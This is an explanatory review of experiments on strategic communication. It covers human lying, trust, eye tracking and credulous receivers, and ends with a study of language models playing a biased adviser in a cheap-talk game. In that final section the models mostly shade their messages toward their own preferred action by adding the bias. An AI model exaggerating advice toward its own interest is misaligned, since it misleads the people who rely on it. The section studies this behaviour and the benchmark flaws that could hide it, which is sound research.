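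Cai and Wang also considered quantal response, or noisy best response. In this model players make mistakes, but they make a mistake less often the more it lowers their expected payoff. In the usual version, the probability of sending a message m is proportional to exp(λU(m)), where U(m) is the message's expected payoff and λ measures precision. At λ = 0 the sender picks at random, and as λ grows he approaches an exact best response. In a quantal response equilibrium, players also allow for each other's errors.

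Such errors can reveal the state to some degree because senders lose more points from them in some states than in others. In Wang and colleagues' game, a sender with a bias of 2 who faces a trusting receiver loses about 53 points by saying "1" in state 1, when "3" would have been best. In state 5, he loses about 193 points by saying "1" instead of "5". He will therefore say "1" by mistake much more often in state 1, which gives receivers a reason to treat "1" as a sign of a low state. Babbling is still possible with such errors, because if receivers ignore every message, senders earn the same from each one and choose among them at random in every state.

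### What senders look at

Wang and colleagues used a head-mounted camera to record where senders looked on a screen of payoffs, because messages alone cannot show how a sender chose them. In the main version of the experiment, students at the California Institute of Technology played 45 rounds with changing partners, at biases of 0, 1 and 2. The senders whose eyes were tracked had to work out the bias from the payoff table.

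From the messages alone, Wang and colleagues classified only one of the 17 senders in this version as level 0, four as level 1, three as level 2 and four as following equilibrium, which in this game is the same as level 3. Another four best-responded to what receivers actually did, and one fitted no type. An aversion to lying strong enough to make a sender completely honest was therefore rare. In a second version, where partners stayed together throughout, about a third of the senders were level 0, but a sender in that version could profit from being believed in later rounds.

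Senders looked at the row of payoffs for the true state for 3.8 seconds on average, and at each of the other rows for 0.7 seconds. A receiver doesn't know the state and has to consider every row, so senders seem to have made little effort to consider the game from the receiver's side. They also looked at their own payoffs about one and a half times as long as at the receiver's. For five of the six tracked senders at levels 1 and 2, the gaze pattern fitted the level inferred from their messages better than any other level.

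This match is weaker evidence than it seems because the differences in fit were often tiny, and because anyone trying to work out the hidden bias had to compare payoffs at the state and at the state plus the bias, where a level-1 sender would also look.

Senders' pupils also widened when they lied. In the 0.8 seconds after a sender made his choice, his pupils were about 2 to 3 percent larger for each step between the message and the true state, at biases of both 1 and 2. The bias itself had no such effect. Pupils widen with both emotional arousal and mental effort, so the result could reflect guilt or the difficulty of working out the right lie.

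To test for guilt, Wang and colleagues compared senders who looked relatively often at the receiver's payoffs with those who looked less. If concern for the receiver restrained lying, those who looked more should have lied less, but at a bias of 2 they lied more. Their messages differed from the true state by 0.88 on average, compared with 0.71 for the other group. Wang and colleagues concluded that guilt could not be the only cause of overcommunication. But a sender may study the receiver's payoffs to predict her choice, so looking at them is a poor measure of concern.

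The senders' eye movements revealed more than their messages did. At a bias of 2, receivers paired with senders whose eyes were tracked earned 80.9 points a round, out of a possible 110. Wang and colleagues calculated that these receivers would have earned 98.0 by combining the message with a record of which rows the sender had looked at longest. The senders did not know that anyone might use their gaze in this way.

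### Beliefs and honesty in the same people

In *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022) tested the two explanations against each other in one experiment. They recruited 240 students at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, 160 of whom played in teams of two. In the main game, which resembled Kawagoe and Takizawa's, the state was Blue or Green with equal probability, and the receiver chose X, Y or Z. The table shows what each player earned.

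| Receiver's choice | Sender's payoff in Blue | Receiver's payoff in Blue | Sender's payoff in Green | Receiver's payoff in Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80 | 80 | 30 | 10 |
| Y | 10 | 10 | 10 | 80 |
| Z | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The sender could say the colour was Blue, Green, or "either Blue or Green", which was true in both states. A sender in state Green would gain by making the receiver believe the state was Blue, so in equilibrium the receiver learns nothing from the message and always chooses Z.

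Lafky and colleagues put senders in teams of two. Before choosing a message, each member told his teammate how he expected receivers to respond to each message, which message he recommended and why. Each then made his choice, and the computer sent one of the two at random. Because the teammate's choice might be the one sent, each member had a reason to give his real views. The researchers could therefore check whether his message was a best response to his own beliefs.

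Senders' messages fit their stated beliefs about the receiver in 85 percent of cases, and in 93 percent of cases where the message was true. The beliefs were far from equilibrium. Only 7 percent of senders' answers described a receiver who always chose Z, while 42 percent described one who took every message literally. Research assistants coded the senders' written reasons and found concern for payoffs in 95 percent and a wish to be truthful in 6 percent. Senders told the truth about equally often whether or not they knew the round would count towards the other team's pay (81 and 79 percent), so generosity seems to have mattered little.

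In this game, the message that best served a sender's own interest was often also true. In state Blue, the exact truth was best for both players. In state Green, a sender who expected the receiver to take messages literally would earn 30 by claiming Blue, 10 by admitting Green and 50 by saying "either". The selfish choice was therefore vague but true, so a sender who disliked lying had no reason to choose another message. The high overlap between true messages and best responses would appear even if senders cared about both honesty and their own earnings.

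In state Green, an aversion to lying can explain few of the cases in which senders did not choose the most profitable message. These cases made up 30 percent of messages, and 24 of those 30 percentage points were lies. If senders had given up profit to avoid lying, most of these messages should have been true.

The result was different in a second game, in which senders announced which side of a coin they would choose, then made their choice, and won if the receiver chose the same side. Of the decisions, 44 percent were not best responses, and about three quarters of those were truthful. Some senders may have kept their word even when it made them less likely to win, though only 8 percent of the written reasons mentioned honesty.

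Lafky and colleagues also measured honesty in a task with no other player to outguess. Each student saw two dice, was asked to report the lower number and earned 10 points for each spot reported. Only 28 percent of reports were true, and most of the false ones claimed a six. Students who were honest about the dice had sent true messages 89 percent of the time in the colour game, compared with 75 percent for those who lied. The difference was clear only for the vague message. Honesty about the dice did not reliably predict whether a sender would name the actual colour, which suggests that honest students avoided false statements but felt no duty to be informative.

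The link between individual senders' truthfulness in the colour game and their honesty about the dice was mostly too weak to detect. In the main regression, senders who were truthful in both rounds of the colour game were 25 percentage points more likely to be honest about the dice than those who lied in both, with a standard error of 14 points. With 78 senders and only one dice report from each, the analysis could easily have missed a moderate relationship. The result rules out honesty as a fixed trait that governs every setting, but honesty could still be a trait with a weaker influence across several settings.

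The experiment is good evidence that beliefs drive most truth-telling when the receiver knows what the sender wants. According to Lafky and colleagues, Wood reached a similar conclusion by estimating both the reasoning levels and the share of honest players in his experiment with vague messages. In Gneezy's experiment, by contrast, receivers knew nothing about the payoffs, and a sender could steer a trusting receiver towards option B only by telling her something false. An aversion to lying is more likely to show there than in a game where a sender can protect his earnings by being vague.

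### Telling the truth to mislead

Gneezy's comparison assumes that a sender who tells the truth gives up a chance of the better option. But the condition (2p − 1)g > c implies that a sender who expects to be disbelieved improves that chance by telling the truth. In *Deception through telling the truth?!*, Sutter (2007) repeated Gneezy's three treatments in euros with 285 pairs in Jena and asked each sender which option they expected the receiver to choose.

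In the three treatments, 44, 35 and 59 percent of senders lied, and another 25, 28 and 32 percent told the truth while expecting the receiver to disbelieve them and choose the option that was worse for her. In the treatment where the sender stood to gain €10, only 9 percent of senders told the truth and expected the receiver to act on it. Sutter counted the truthful senders who expected disbelief as deceivers. He found support for this in videotaped discussions among teams of senders, which showed that most teams that sent the true message intended to mislead.

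Such senders cannot account for the whole gap between lying and dictator choices in Gneezy's data. That gap averages 31 percentage points over the three treatments, and only about 20 percent of his senders expected the receiver to go against their message. Even if all of them wanted option B and told the truth to get it, about a third of the gap would remain. But this calculation relies on senders' stated expectations, and a sender who has just tried to deceive someone may not want to admit it.

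Blazquiz-Pulido, Polonio and Bilancini (2024), in *Who's the deceiver?*, checked these statements against behaviour. In a preregistered online experiment, 593 senders in the United States played Gneezy's game with a gain of 5 or 50 pence at stake. Each also played a version in which the sender's message, rather than the receiver's choice, decided which option both players got. A sender who had told the truth only because he expected the receiver not to believe him would have to lie in this version to get option B.

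Of the 68 truthful senders who said they expected disbelief, 27 told the truth again. Blazquiz-Pulido and colleagues classed these 27 as pessimists rather than deceivers, so Sutter's method had misjudged 40 percent of the group. It also made the opposite error, since 56 of the 233 truthful senders who said they expected to be believed lied once their message decided the outcome. Overall, the new method classed 62.5 percent of senders as trying to deceive, compared with 49.1 percent under Sutter's.

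About a third of the senders, 204 of 593, told the truth in both versions. The share was 53 percent when the sender could gain 5 pence at a cost of 50 pence to the receiver, and 19 percent when the sender could gain 50 pence at the same cost. Limited reasoning cannot explain their honesty in the second version, where there was no receiver's response to predict. They must have disliked lying or wanted the receiver to have the money. This experiment cannot separate these motives, because the true message also gave the receiver the better option.

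### Lies that earn the sender nothing

Concern about the other player's earnings can also make senders less truthful. *Strategic information transmission and social preferences*, by Cabrales, Feri and colleagues (2025), describes a game in which senders often lied with no money to gain. Each player and an object had a colour, black or white. The object was useful to a player only if their colours matched. The sender knew all three colours and told the receiver that the object was black or white. The receiver, who knew only her own colour, then made a high, medium or low bid.

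If the object matched the sender's colour, he wanted the receiver to bid low. If it did not, he earned the same whatever she did, but a receiver who believed the truth and bid accordingly would earn more than he did. In one equilibrium of the game, senders tell the truth except when both players want the object. In the experiment, some senders told the truth even then, as earlier results would suggest, but many lied when they did not want the object.

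Envy can outweigh a lying cost in this situation. Suppose the sender loses α for every point by which the receiver is ahead of him. If the truth would put her ahead by D points and a lie by only D′, his own earnings are the same either way and he lies when

α(D − D′) > c

Cabrales and colleagues used a separate task to measure how much each participant cared about differences in earnings, and they also measured most participants' aversion to lying. A model with both motives best fitted about 40 percent of senders, and a model in which senders cared only about their own money best fitted about 30 percent. Senders also lied significantly less in a version where the players' interests never conflicted, so the possibility of conflict seems to have made them less willing to help even in rounds where they had nothing to lose.

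In the Crawford-Sobel game, this motive has no effect when the bias is zero, because both players always earn the same. The near-perfect honesty that Hsieh and Wang found at zero bias may therefore depend on equal payoffs as well as on shared interests. An adviser whose own pay doesn't depend on the client's choice may still mislead a client who would otherwise end up richer than the adviser.

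## How far human receivers trust messages

A sender can mislead a receiver only if the receiver relies on the message. In equilibrium, receivers rely on messages less as the sender's bias grows, and they ignore them once the bias is too large for any information to get through. In their five-state game, Cai and Wang measured human receivers' reliance on messages by the correlation between the message and the receiver's action.

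| Bias | Equilibrium correlation | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.54 |

Receivers relied on messages less as the bias rose, as predicted, but at a bias of 4 their reliance was still far above zero. The rows for biases of 1.2 and 2 are weaker evidence of over-trust because this benchmark, too, depends on which numbers senders use for an interval. If senders used a single number for each interval, the equilibrium correlation would be 1. At a bias of 4, the benchmark is zero whichever numbers they use.

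Receivers might defer to the sender because the sender knows something they don't. Cai and Wang tested this in the session where the sender's own information was wrong one time in ten. The correlation was higher than in the main sessions at a bias of 2 (0.86) and lower at a bias of 4 (0.46), and they concluded that deference to experts plays little part. The test was weak, since the sender still knew much more than the receiver.

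In Gneezy's two-option game, 78 percent of receivers chose the option that the message recommended. They did not know about the conflict of interest, so their trust does not contradict the theory. In Sánchez-Pagés and Vorsatz's game, receivers knew that the sender's interests were opposed to theirs. Some who trusted a lie then gave up money to punish the liar, which suggests that they had expected the truth and were not just guessing.

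### When following messages pays

A receiver who relies on messages more than she would in equilibrium may still be making the best choice available. Suppose the better option pays her $10 and the worse one nothing, and the senders she meets tell the truth 70 percent of the time. She earns an average of $7 if she follows every message, but only $5 if she picks at random, as an equilibrium receiver might.

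More generally, if a share t of messages is true and she follows a share q of them, she picks the better option with probability

qt + (1 − q)(1 − t)

When more than half of the messages are true, a receiver's expected payoff rises with the share she follows, so she should follow every message. If 70 percent are true and she follows only 70 percent, she earns just $5.80 on average.

When a receiver has a safe alternative, messages must be true more often for her to gain by following them. In the colour game that Lafky and colleagues used, a receiver who hears "Blue" can take a certain 50 points or choose X, which gives her 80 points if the state is Blue and 10 if it is Green. X gives her more on average only if the state is Blue more than 57 percent of the times she hears that message.

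Receivers in Gneezy's experiment were better off, on average, trusting the message. Averaged over his three treatments, 35 percent of senders lied. A receiver who followed every message would have earned $2.42 less on average than one who always got the better option, while a receiver who chose at random would have earned $3.50 less. Following was slightly worse than guessing in the treatment where 52 percent of senders lied, but receivers could not tell which treatment they were in. The 22 percent who went against the message therefore trusted too little to maximize their expected earnings.

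### Trust at a large bias

In Cai and Wang's game, by contrast, receivers lost money by trusting messages when the bias was 4. The table compares the average state when each message was sent with the average action receivers chose. The last column gives the action that would have earned receivers the most.

| Message | Average state | Average action | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1" | 2.9 | 2.8 | 2 |
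| "3" | 3.8 | 4.1 | 3 |
| "5" | 3.3 | 4.3 | 3 |
| "7" | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4 |
| "9" | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6 |

On average, receivers corrected for more than three quarters of the exaggeration after "7" and "9", but for less than half of it after "5". They earned 65.8 points a round, less than the 71.6 they would have earned by ignoring every message and choosing 5. Cai and Wang calculated that a receiver who took every message literally would have earned 58.2 points, and one who responded optimally to the actual messages would have earned 76.6.

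Most of this large loss came from the spread of receivers' actions around the average, since the average actions were close to the best ones. Cai and Wang's counts imply that receivers would have earned about 75 points if they had all chosen the average action for each message, rounded to a whole number. Instead, after the message "9", for example, half of the receivers chose 7 or more and nearly half chose between 4 and 6.

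Players differed widely in how they read messages, with some trusting them far too much and others ignoring useful information. Of the 32 players in the longest session, Cai and Wang classified three as literal receivers and three as level-1 receivers, who assume the sender has named the action he wants. Eleven mostly ignored the messages, nine came close to the best response, and six fitted no pattern.

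The loss disappeared in the two sessions where penalties for missing the target were smaller and rose less steeply with distance, so that large errors lost receivers fewer points. At a bias of 4, receivers in those sessions earned 80.5 and 86.5 points, slightly more than the 79.7 and 86.0 they would have earned by ignoring messages.

### Buyers who believed too much

In a market, credulous buyers can increase trade while making themselves poorer. Suppose a used car is worth $2,000, $6,000 or $10,000 to its owner, with equal probability, and $1,000 more to a buyer who cannot tell which. If she bids $10,000, every owner sells, and she gets a car worth $7,000 to her on average. If she bids $6,000, owners of the best cars refuse, and the average falls to $5,000. She can profit only from a bid close to $2,000, so only the worst cars sell, even though a sale of any car could benefit both sides,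 a problem economists call adverse selection.

Forsythe, Lundholm and Rietz (1999) studied a market of this type in *Cheap Talk, Fraud, and Adverse Selection in Financial Markets*. According to Blume and colleagues, assets had low, medium or high quality, and in one treatment sellers could make any claim about quality before the buyer bid. Theory predicted that the market would fail with or without these claims. Players alternated between buying and selling over 22 rounds, so buyers knew from their own experience as sellers how tempting it was to exaggerate.

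Buyers nevertheless often believed overoptimistic claims and bid more than the asset was worth. More assets changed hands than in the treatment without messages, and total earnings rose. In the car example, suppose a car is worth $6,000 to its owner and $7,000 to a buyer. The owner might call it one of the best and sell it for $10,000. The buyer loses $3,000 and the seller gains $4,000, so together they are $1,000 better off. The extra trade in the experiment came mainly from such overpayment, and much less from honest messages.

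Receivers were also credulous in an investment game described in *Information Asymmetry and Deception* (Clots-Figueras, Hernán González and Kujal, 2015). An investor decided how much money to entrust to another player. Only the other player knew the multiplier that would be applied to the money, and that player could send the investor a message about it before the decision. Although 66 percent of these messages were false, almost half of the investors believed the message they received. These figures do not show how much investors lost by believing the messages, because a false message may be close to the truth, and some senders understated the multiplier.

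### Too little suspicion of silence

Receivers can also go wrong when senders cannot lie. Suppose a seller knows the quality of his product, a whole number from 1 to 5, and can either prove it or stay silent. He wants the buyer's estimate to be as high as possible, and she wants it to be accurate. If every seller stayed silent, she would estimate 3, so sellers with a 4 or a 5 would do better to reveal it. Only sellers with a 1, 2 or 3 would then stay silent, and her estimate for a silent seller would fall to 2. A seller with a 3 would now gain by revealing it, which would lower that estimate to 1.5, and then a seller with a 2 would gain by revealing it too. In equilibrium, the buyer assumes that a silent seller's product has a quality of 1.

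Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this argument in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* Senders disclosed favourable information but often withheld less favourable information. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence and thought the withheld information was more favourable than it was. They were therefore too trusting by both benchmarks. Senders predicted receivers' estimates accurately on average, and those who expected more generous estimates withheld more.

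Forbidding senders to stay silent does not ensure that receivers learn the truth if senders can make it hard to read. In the experiment in *Complex Disclosure* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2018), senders had to report truthfully but could choose how complicated to make the report. They often chose complicated reports and benefited because receivers made systematic mistakes in reading them.

Receivers take some account of whether a sender can lie. In experiments that Frechette (2017) presented, they responded more to messages when the information was verifiable. Many people seem to understand that a verifiable claim deserves more trust than an unverifiable one, but fail to ask why a sender who could prove something has chosen not to.

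### Inflated promises

Receivers sometimes discount exaggeration correctly, even without practice. In an experiment reported in *Communication in context* (Casella, Kartik and colleagues, 2018), a sender promised a receiver a share of $10 if she agreed to play. If she refused, each got $2. If she agreed, he could divide the $10 however he liked, regardless of his promise. In a second version, two senders made promises and the receiver chose between them. The experiment ran in a laboratory with 189 people and online with 994.

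Competition raised the average promise in the laboratory from $4.90 to $5.90, but it did not significantly change what senders gave, what receivers expected or how often receivers agreed to play. Receivers gave the larger promises some weight but did not take them literally.

Casella and colleagues found that with one sender, a promise of $6 was rare and a bad sign, since more than half of those who made it gave nothing. With two competing senders, fewer than a fifth of those who promised $6 gave nothing, and on average they gave about as much as those who promised $5. In the laboratory, receivers most often expected $5 when a competing sender promised $6, and their expectations closely resembled those after a lone sender promised $5.

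Players in the laboratory got no feedback between rounds, so they must have already had this understanding of competition when they arrived. The pattern was weaker online, where players still most often expected $6 after a competing promise of $6. Exaggerated promises may also be easier to interpret than exaggerated facts, because an even split is an obvious guess about what a reasonably fair person will give.

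Competition can also make receivers suspicious for no good reason. The working paper *Truth and Trust in Communication* reports an experiment in which players did a cooperative or competitive exercise before a game like Gneezy's. The competitive exercise made receivers trust the advice less, but it did not make senders less honest. The best response to the advice was therefore the same in both groups, so at least one group followed it too often or not often enough.

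### Cautious market entrants

In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Strategically Interacting Audiences* (Li and Peeters, 2016), receivers seem to have made too little use of informative messages. The sender was a firm already in a market, and two receivers decided separately whether to enter it. The market was small, medium or large with equal probability, and only the sender knew which. The sender earned more when the receivers stayed out, so it had a reason to call the market small whatever the true size. The only equilibria are babbling ones, in which messages carry no information. The treatment with messages had 96 players, who played 50 rounds in groups that changed every round.

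Only 43 percent of messages were true, but they carried some information. A receiver who stayed out earned 4 points. One who entered earned 4 + 2(c − m), where m was the number of firms in the market, including the sender's, and c was the market's capacity, set at 1.5, 2.5 or 4. If a receiver expects a capacity of C on average and thinks the other will enter with probability p, entering earns her

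2(C − 2 − p)

more than staying out. When both receivers use the same strategy and C is between 2 and 3, equilibrium therefore requires each to enter with probability C − 2. Li and Peeters calculated this probability for each message, given how senders actually behaved.

| Message | Entry in equilibrium, given senders' behaviour | Observed entry |
|---|---|---|
| "Small" | 61% | 45% |
| "Medium" | 64% | 55% |
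| "Large" | 100% | 81% |
| No message possible | 67% | 51% |

Receivers entered less often than they should have after every message, and Li and Peeters suggest that they were too cautious. This is weak evidence that receivers distrusted the messages, because they were just as reluctant to enter in the treatment without messages, and their entry rates after "small" and "large" differed by about as much as predicted. Senders who said "small" wanted receivers to stay out, so too little entry after that message looks more like too much trust.

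Receivers' caution did not lower their earnings as a group. Each could have earned more by entering more often, but when one stayed out, the other faced less competition. Receivers averaged 4.14 points, compared with 4.00 in equilibrium. With full information about the market they averaged 4.69, so the messages they received raised their earnings by much less than honest messages could have.

### How credulous receivers keep messages informative

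The credulity of some receivers can benefit the others. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani showed that exaggerated reports can be informative when some receivers take them literally, just as they can when the sender has lying costs. Suppose a share h of homeowners take the roofer's report literally, the rest know how he reports, and he cannot tell them apart. As in the version with lying costs, he can report any figure, however high, and he adds a fixed amount d to the true figure.

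The calibrated homeowners subtract d and choose the true figure, which is b below his target. The literal ones choose the reported figure, which is d − b above it. If he exaggerated slightly more, he would move both groups' actions up. This would bring him closer to his target with the first group and take him further from it with the second. The two effects balance when (1 − h)b = h(d − b), which gives

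d = b/h

When the contractor's bias is 0.12 and half of the homeowners take his figure literally, he adds 0.24 to the true figure. The calibrated homeowners, who allow for the exaggeration, recover the true figure exactly, even though he has no aversion to lying. He limits the exaggeration only because he risks selling far too much work to someone who believes him.

This restraint weakens as literal homeowners become rarer. If only a quarter are literal, he adds 0.48, and each of them replaces 0.48 too much. Each one's loss is the square of that amount, so it quadruples when their share of the population halves. Teaching some people to discount exaggeration therefore protects them but increases the losses of those who still believe what they hear.

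The formula for exaggeration with literal receivers has the same form as the one for lying costs, d = b/k, so steady exaggeration alone does not show which of the two restrains senders. In Cai and Wang's longest session, however, literal receivers were probably too rare to explain much. Only about one player in ten was literal, so with a bias of 4 the formula predicts that senders would add about 40 to a state that never exceeded 9. The payoffs in that game differ somewhat from those in the model, but senders who knew how few receivers were literal and had no objection to lying would still have said "9" nearly always. Those who said less must have overestimated receivers' credulity, disliked lying or made mistakes.

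### Feedback, experience and punishment

Cai and Wang's receivers did not become more sceptical with experience. In the session with 31 rounds at a bias of 4, the correlation between message and action was 0.50 in the first five rounds and 0.56 in the last six. Receivers earned 67.8 points a round at the start and 61.6 at the end, a difference that could be due to chance.

Receivers had little to learn from, however, because each player received messages in only about half of the rounds. Given how often senders sent "1", a typical receiver got it about once in the whole session, which is not enough to tell what it usually meant.

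Richer feedback helped receivers more. Repeated feedback made Jin, Luca and Martin's receivers more suspicious of silence. Receivers also became less gullible in Blume, DeJong, Kim and Sprinkle's 60-round experiment with public summaries, but some kept making a mistake that Blume and colleagues call "sucker behavior". Senders in this experiment recommended an action, and some recommendations revealed the state. Receivers could have used that information to choose a better action for themselves, but many simply followed the recommendation.

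Sánchez-Pagés and Vorsatz found that receivers punish senders who lie, even though punishing costs the receivers more money. Among selfish players who never meet again, the power to punish should make no difference, because receivers would not pay to use it and senders would have no reason to fear punishment. According to Behnk (2017), Eisenkopf and colleagues found that receivers punished senders more harshly the more the senders had tried to gain from the lie.

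Punishment can deter a lie only if the sender expects to lose more from the penalty than he gains from the lie. A sender with no aversion to lying who expects to gain $6 from a lie will still tell it if he faces a 50 percent chance of a $10 penalty. The chance of a penalty also depends on whether the receiver discovers the truth, and Behnk's analysis predicts fewer honest messages when discovery becomes half as likely. If senders lie just as often under the threat of punishment, a receiver who trusts them more because she can punish them will lose more money to lies and also pay to punish the liars.

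## Language-model senders in the standard cheap-talk game

In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani and colleagues had language models play the sender in the version of the Crawford-Sobel game used in the roofer example.

The researchers began with four models: GPT-4o from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from Anthropic, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite from Google and Llama 3.3 70B from Meta. Each model sent one message for each of the same 200 states at every combination of five biases (0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12) and three prompt frames, for 12,000 messages in all. The researchers registered this plan in advance. They later added four reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3. These additions and some further experiments brought the total to 39,569 messages.

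All three prompts gave the model the state and the bias and asked for one short message with no explanation. The neutral prompt added both players' payoff formulas. The payoff prompt told the model to maximise its own payoff and to aim for an action close to the state plus b. The honesty prompt called the model an advisor, gave its payoff formula and included the sentence "Accurate and honest communication is important."

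No human or model played the receiver, so the researchers used the collected messages to estimate what a calibrated receiver would infer from each one, and computed both players' losses from those estimates. The models received no feedback on their messages or the resulting losses.

### Near-full revelation

Across the eight models, messages removed 96 percent of the uncertainty about the state at the smallest bias, 0.01, and 82 percent at the largest, 0.12. In equilibrium, messages would remove at most 53 percent and 18 percent, so the models revealed 1.8 times and 4.5 times that limit.

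The table gives more detail for the first four models. The last column is the straight line that best fits the numbers they sent, where s is the state.

| Bias b | Equilibrium informativeness | Observed informativeness | Receiver's loss in equilibrium | Receiver's loss with these messages | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.0004 | 0.000 + 1.000s |
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.94 | 0.0033 | 0.0017 | 0.007 + 0.999s |
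| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.0132 | 0.0010 | 0.035 + 0.994s |
| 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.0263 | 0.0035 | 0.077 + 0.968s |
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.0352 | 0.0103 | 0.130 + 0.904s |

The eight-model averages are higher than these at both ends of the range, so the reasoning models must have revealed slightly more than the older ones.

Hasani Balyani and colleagues summarise the pattern as announcing the state plus the bias, b. Human senders exaggerate in a similar way, though less regularly. The summary fits well at the smaller biases. At a bias of 0.12, however, the fitted line lies 0.13 above the state at the bottom of the range, 0.08 above it in the middle and 0.03 above it at the top. The line should flatten somewhat, because actions cannot exceed 1 and a sender has little reason to name a higher number. But a sender who always added 0.12 and stopped at 1 would produce a slope of 0.96, and the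 observed slope is 0.90, so senders must have added less than the bias in some messages about high states.

Irregular additions like these probably also explain much of the fall in informativeness as the bias rises. Adding the same amount to every message loses no information, and capping messages at 1 would lower informativeness by only about 4 percentage points at a bias of 0.12. But if a model adds the bias only sometimes, a receiver cannot tell which state a number refers to. The fall is therefore weak evidence of the strategic vagueness that Crawford and Sobel predicted. The size of the fall also varied greatly between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost equally informative at every bias, while GPT-4o's score fell by about 0.22 for each increase of 0.1 in the bias.

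The largest bias in the study is fairly small. Messages can carry some information in equilibrium until b reaches 0.25. Cai and Wang's biases were about 0.06, 0.15, 0.25 and 0.5 of the range of states, and human overcommunication was clearest at 0.5. The language-model study doesn't show how the models would behave with a bias that large.

### What could produce "state plus b"

A level-1 sender adds exactly b, which is the best response to a literal receiver. The formula for a mixed population of receivers, d = b/h, also gives b when every receiver is literal (h = 1). The formula for lying costs, d = b/k, gives b when k = 1, meaning that the sender minds misstating the state by some amount as much as missing his target by that amount. As with human senders, we can't tell the sender's motive from the size of the addition.

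Both formulas come from a model without a highest state. According to Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, when the state has an upper limit, messages can fully reveal it only up to some threshold below that limit. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) shows that some senders pool on the highest messages however strong the lying cost is. The game that the models played has a highest state, so adding a constant to every state is not an equilibrium, even for senders who dislike lying.

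A simpler explanation is that the model just adds b to the state, which requires no beliefs about the receiver. The payoff prompt gives "the state plus b" as the sender's goal, and the other two prompts include it in the payoff formula.

Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested whether the first four models understood the game by asking each of them 15 times for the receiver's ideal action and the sender's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered correctly every time, GPT-4o 13 times, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 10 times and Llama once. Llama still seems to have added the bias to its messages, even though it could rarely give the ideal actions when asked. The researchers suggest that it may simply have echoed the state it had been given, but the line fitted to its messages would then have started at zero. They fitted a separate line to each model's messages, and all four lines started between 0.05 and 0.08, close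 to the average bias of 0.0625.

### Two faulty measurements

The scoring method originally specified for the benchmark would have hidden the main result. It converted each message into a sentence embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and used regression to predict the state from that list. Almost all the messages were bare numbers such as "0.0592", and embeddings represent the size of a number very poorly. With this method, the first four models had an average informativeness of 0.30 at the positive biases, close to the equilibrium average of 0.32, so a reader could have concluded that the models communicated about as much as theory predicts.

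A check at zero bias revealed the fault. At zero bias the sender and receiver have the same interests, so the sender has no reason to hide anything and a working decoder should recover the state almost perfectly. The researchers had decided to reject any decoder that explained less than 80 percent of the variation in the state, but this one explained only 53 percent. They replaced it with a decoder that reads the number in the message and uses embeddings only for messages without one. The new decoder explained 99 percent, and average informativeness rose to 0.86. A cruder decoder that used the stated number directly gave 0.70, still more than twice the equilibrium value.

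The method for counting intervals had a different fault, which was that it penalized steps too heavily. It fitted a series of steps to the receiver's action as the state rises, and chose the number of steps with the lowest sum of error and penalty. The penalty was meant to avoid fitting steps to random noise, but with 200 states it was 5.3 per step, while the total variation to be explained was only about 17. For a sender who reveals everything, one step leaves an error of 16.7 and scores 22.0 with the penalty, two steps score 14.8, and three score 17.8. The method therefore chose two, and it would have chosen two even for a sender who used all seven equilibrium intervals at a bias of 0.01.

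At a bias of 0.12, the most informative equilibrium has two intervals. The faulty count averaged 1.92, which looked like almost perfect equilibrium play. The researchers later corrected the penalty and tested the new version on artificial senders with a known number of intervals.

### A false report or a recommendation

Whether the models were honest depends on what their messages mean. Suppose the state is 0.40, the bias is 0.12 and a model sends "0.52". The message is false if it means "the state is 0.52". If it means "choose 0.52", it is a recommendation, which is neither true nor false, and it accurately reflects the sender's preferred action.

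Theorists usually assume what a message means. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, for example, treat each message as a literal statement about the state. The prompts in *Truthful AI Advisors* don't specify a meaning, and none of them asks the model to report the state or recommend an action. The neutral and honesty prompts say that the receiver will choose an action between 0 and 1 after reading the message, and the payoff prompt says which action each player wants. It is therefore at least as natural to read a bare number as a suggested action as to read it as a report of the state.

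Under Sobel's definitions, a message with no accepted meaning is neither a lie nor true. A bare "0.52" is such a message here because the prompts give it no meaning. "The state is 0.52" would be a lie, but the researchers' software extracted the number from each message without checking whether the message was true.

People who can write freely often distinguish between describing the state and suggesting an action. When Minozzi and Woon gave human senders an empty text box, their assistants found that 46 percent of messages named the receiver's target, the number she was trying to match, and about 30 percent named an action for her to take. One sender wrote, "Your target is 75, but can you put 90 cause I'm honest, pleaseeee", which makes a claim that can be checked against the state and then a request.

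So the study shows that the models' messages were informative, but not that they were honest. On either reading of the messages, a calibrated receiver recovers the state, while a receiver who simply adopts the number, as a fact or as disinterested advice, ends up 0.12 too high.

A model by Bertomeu and Cheynel suggests why informativeness is a poor substitute for literal truth. The sender's language describes the state imperfectly, and the sender faces one penalty for departing from the literal message and another for leaving the receiver with a wrong belief. Increasing the penalty for departing from the literal message reduces exaggeration but makes messages less informative, because the sender sticks more closely to the imperfect language. Increasing the penalty for wrong beliefs makes messages more informative but also increases the predictable exaggeration. A sender who cared only about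 being correctly understood could therefore score higher on this benchmark than one who cared about literal truth, despite using less accurate wording.

### Prompts for honesty and for payoff

Hasani Balyani and colleagues expected the payoff prompt to make messages less informative than the honesty prompt. On a scale from 0 to 1, messages from the first four models were 0.037 more informative under the payoff prompt when measured with the main decoder, and 0.022 less informative when measured with the cruder one. Both differences are tiny, and the researchers concluded that the wording had little effect on how much the models revealed.

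However, informativeness would not reflect the change that matters most for honesty. If a model had sent "0.40" under the honesty prompt and "0.52" under the payoff prompt, with equal consistency, its score would have been the same under both.

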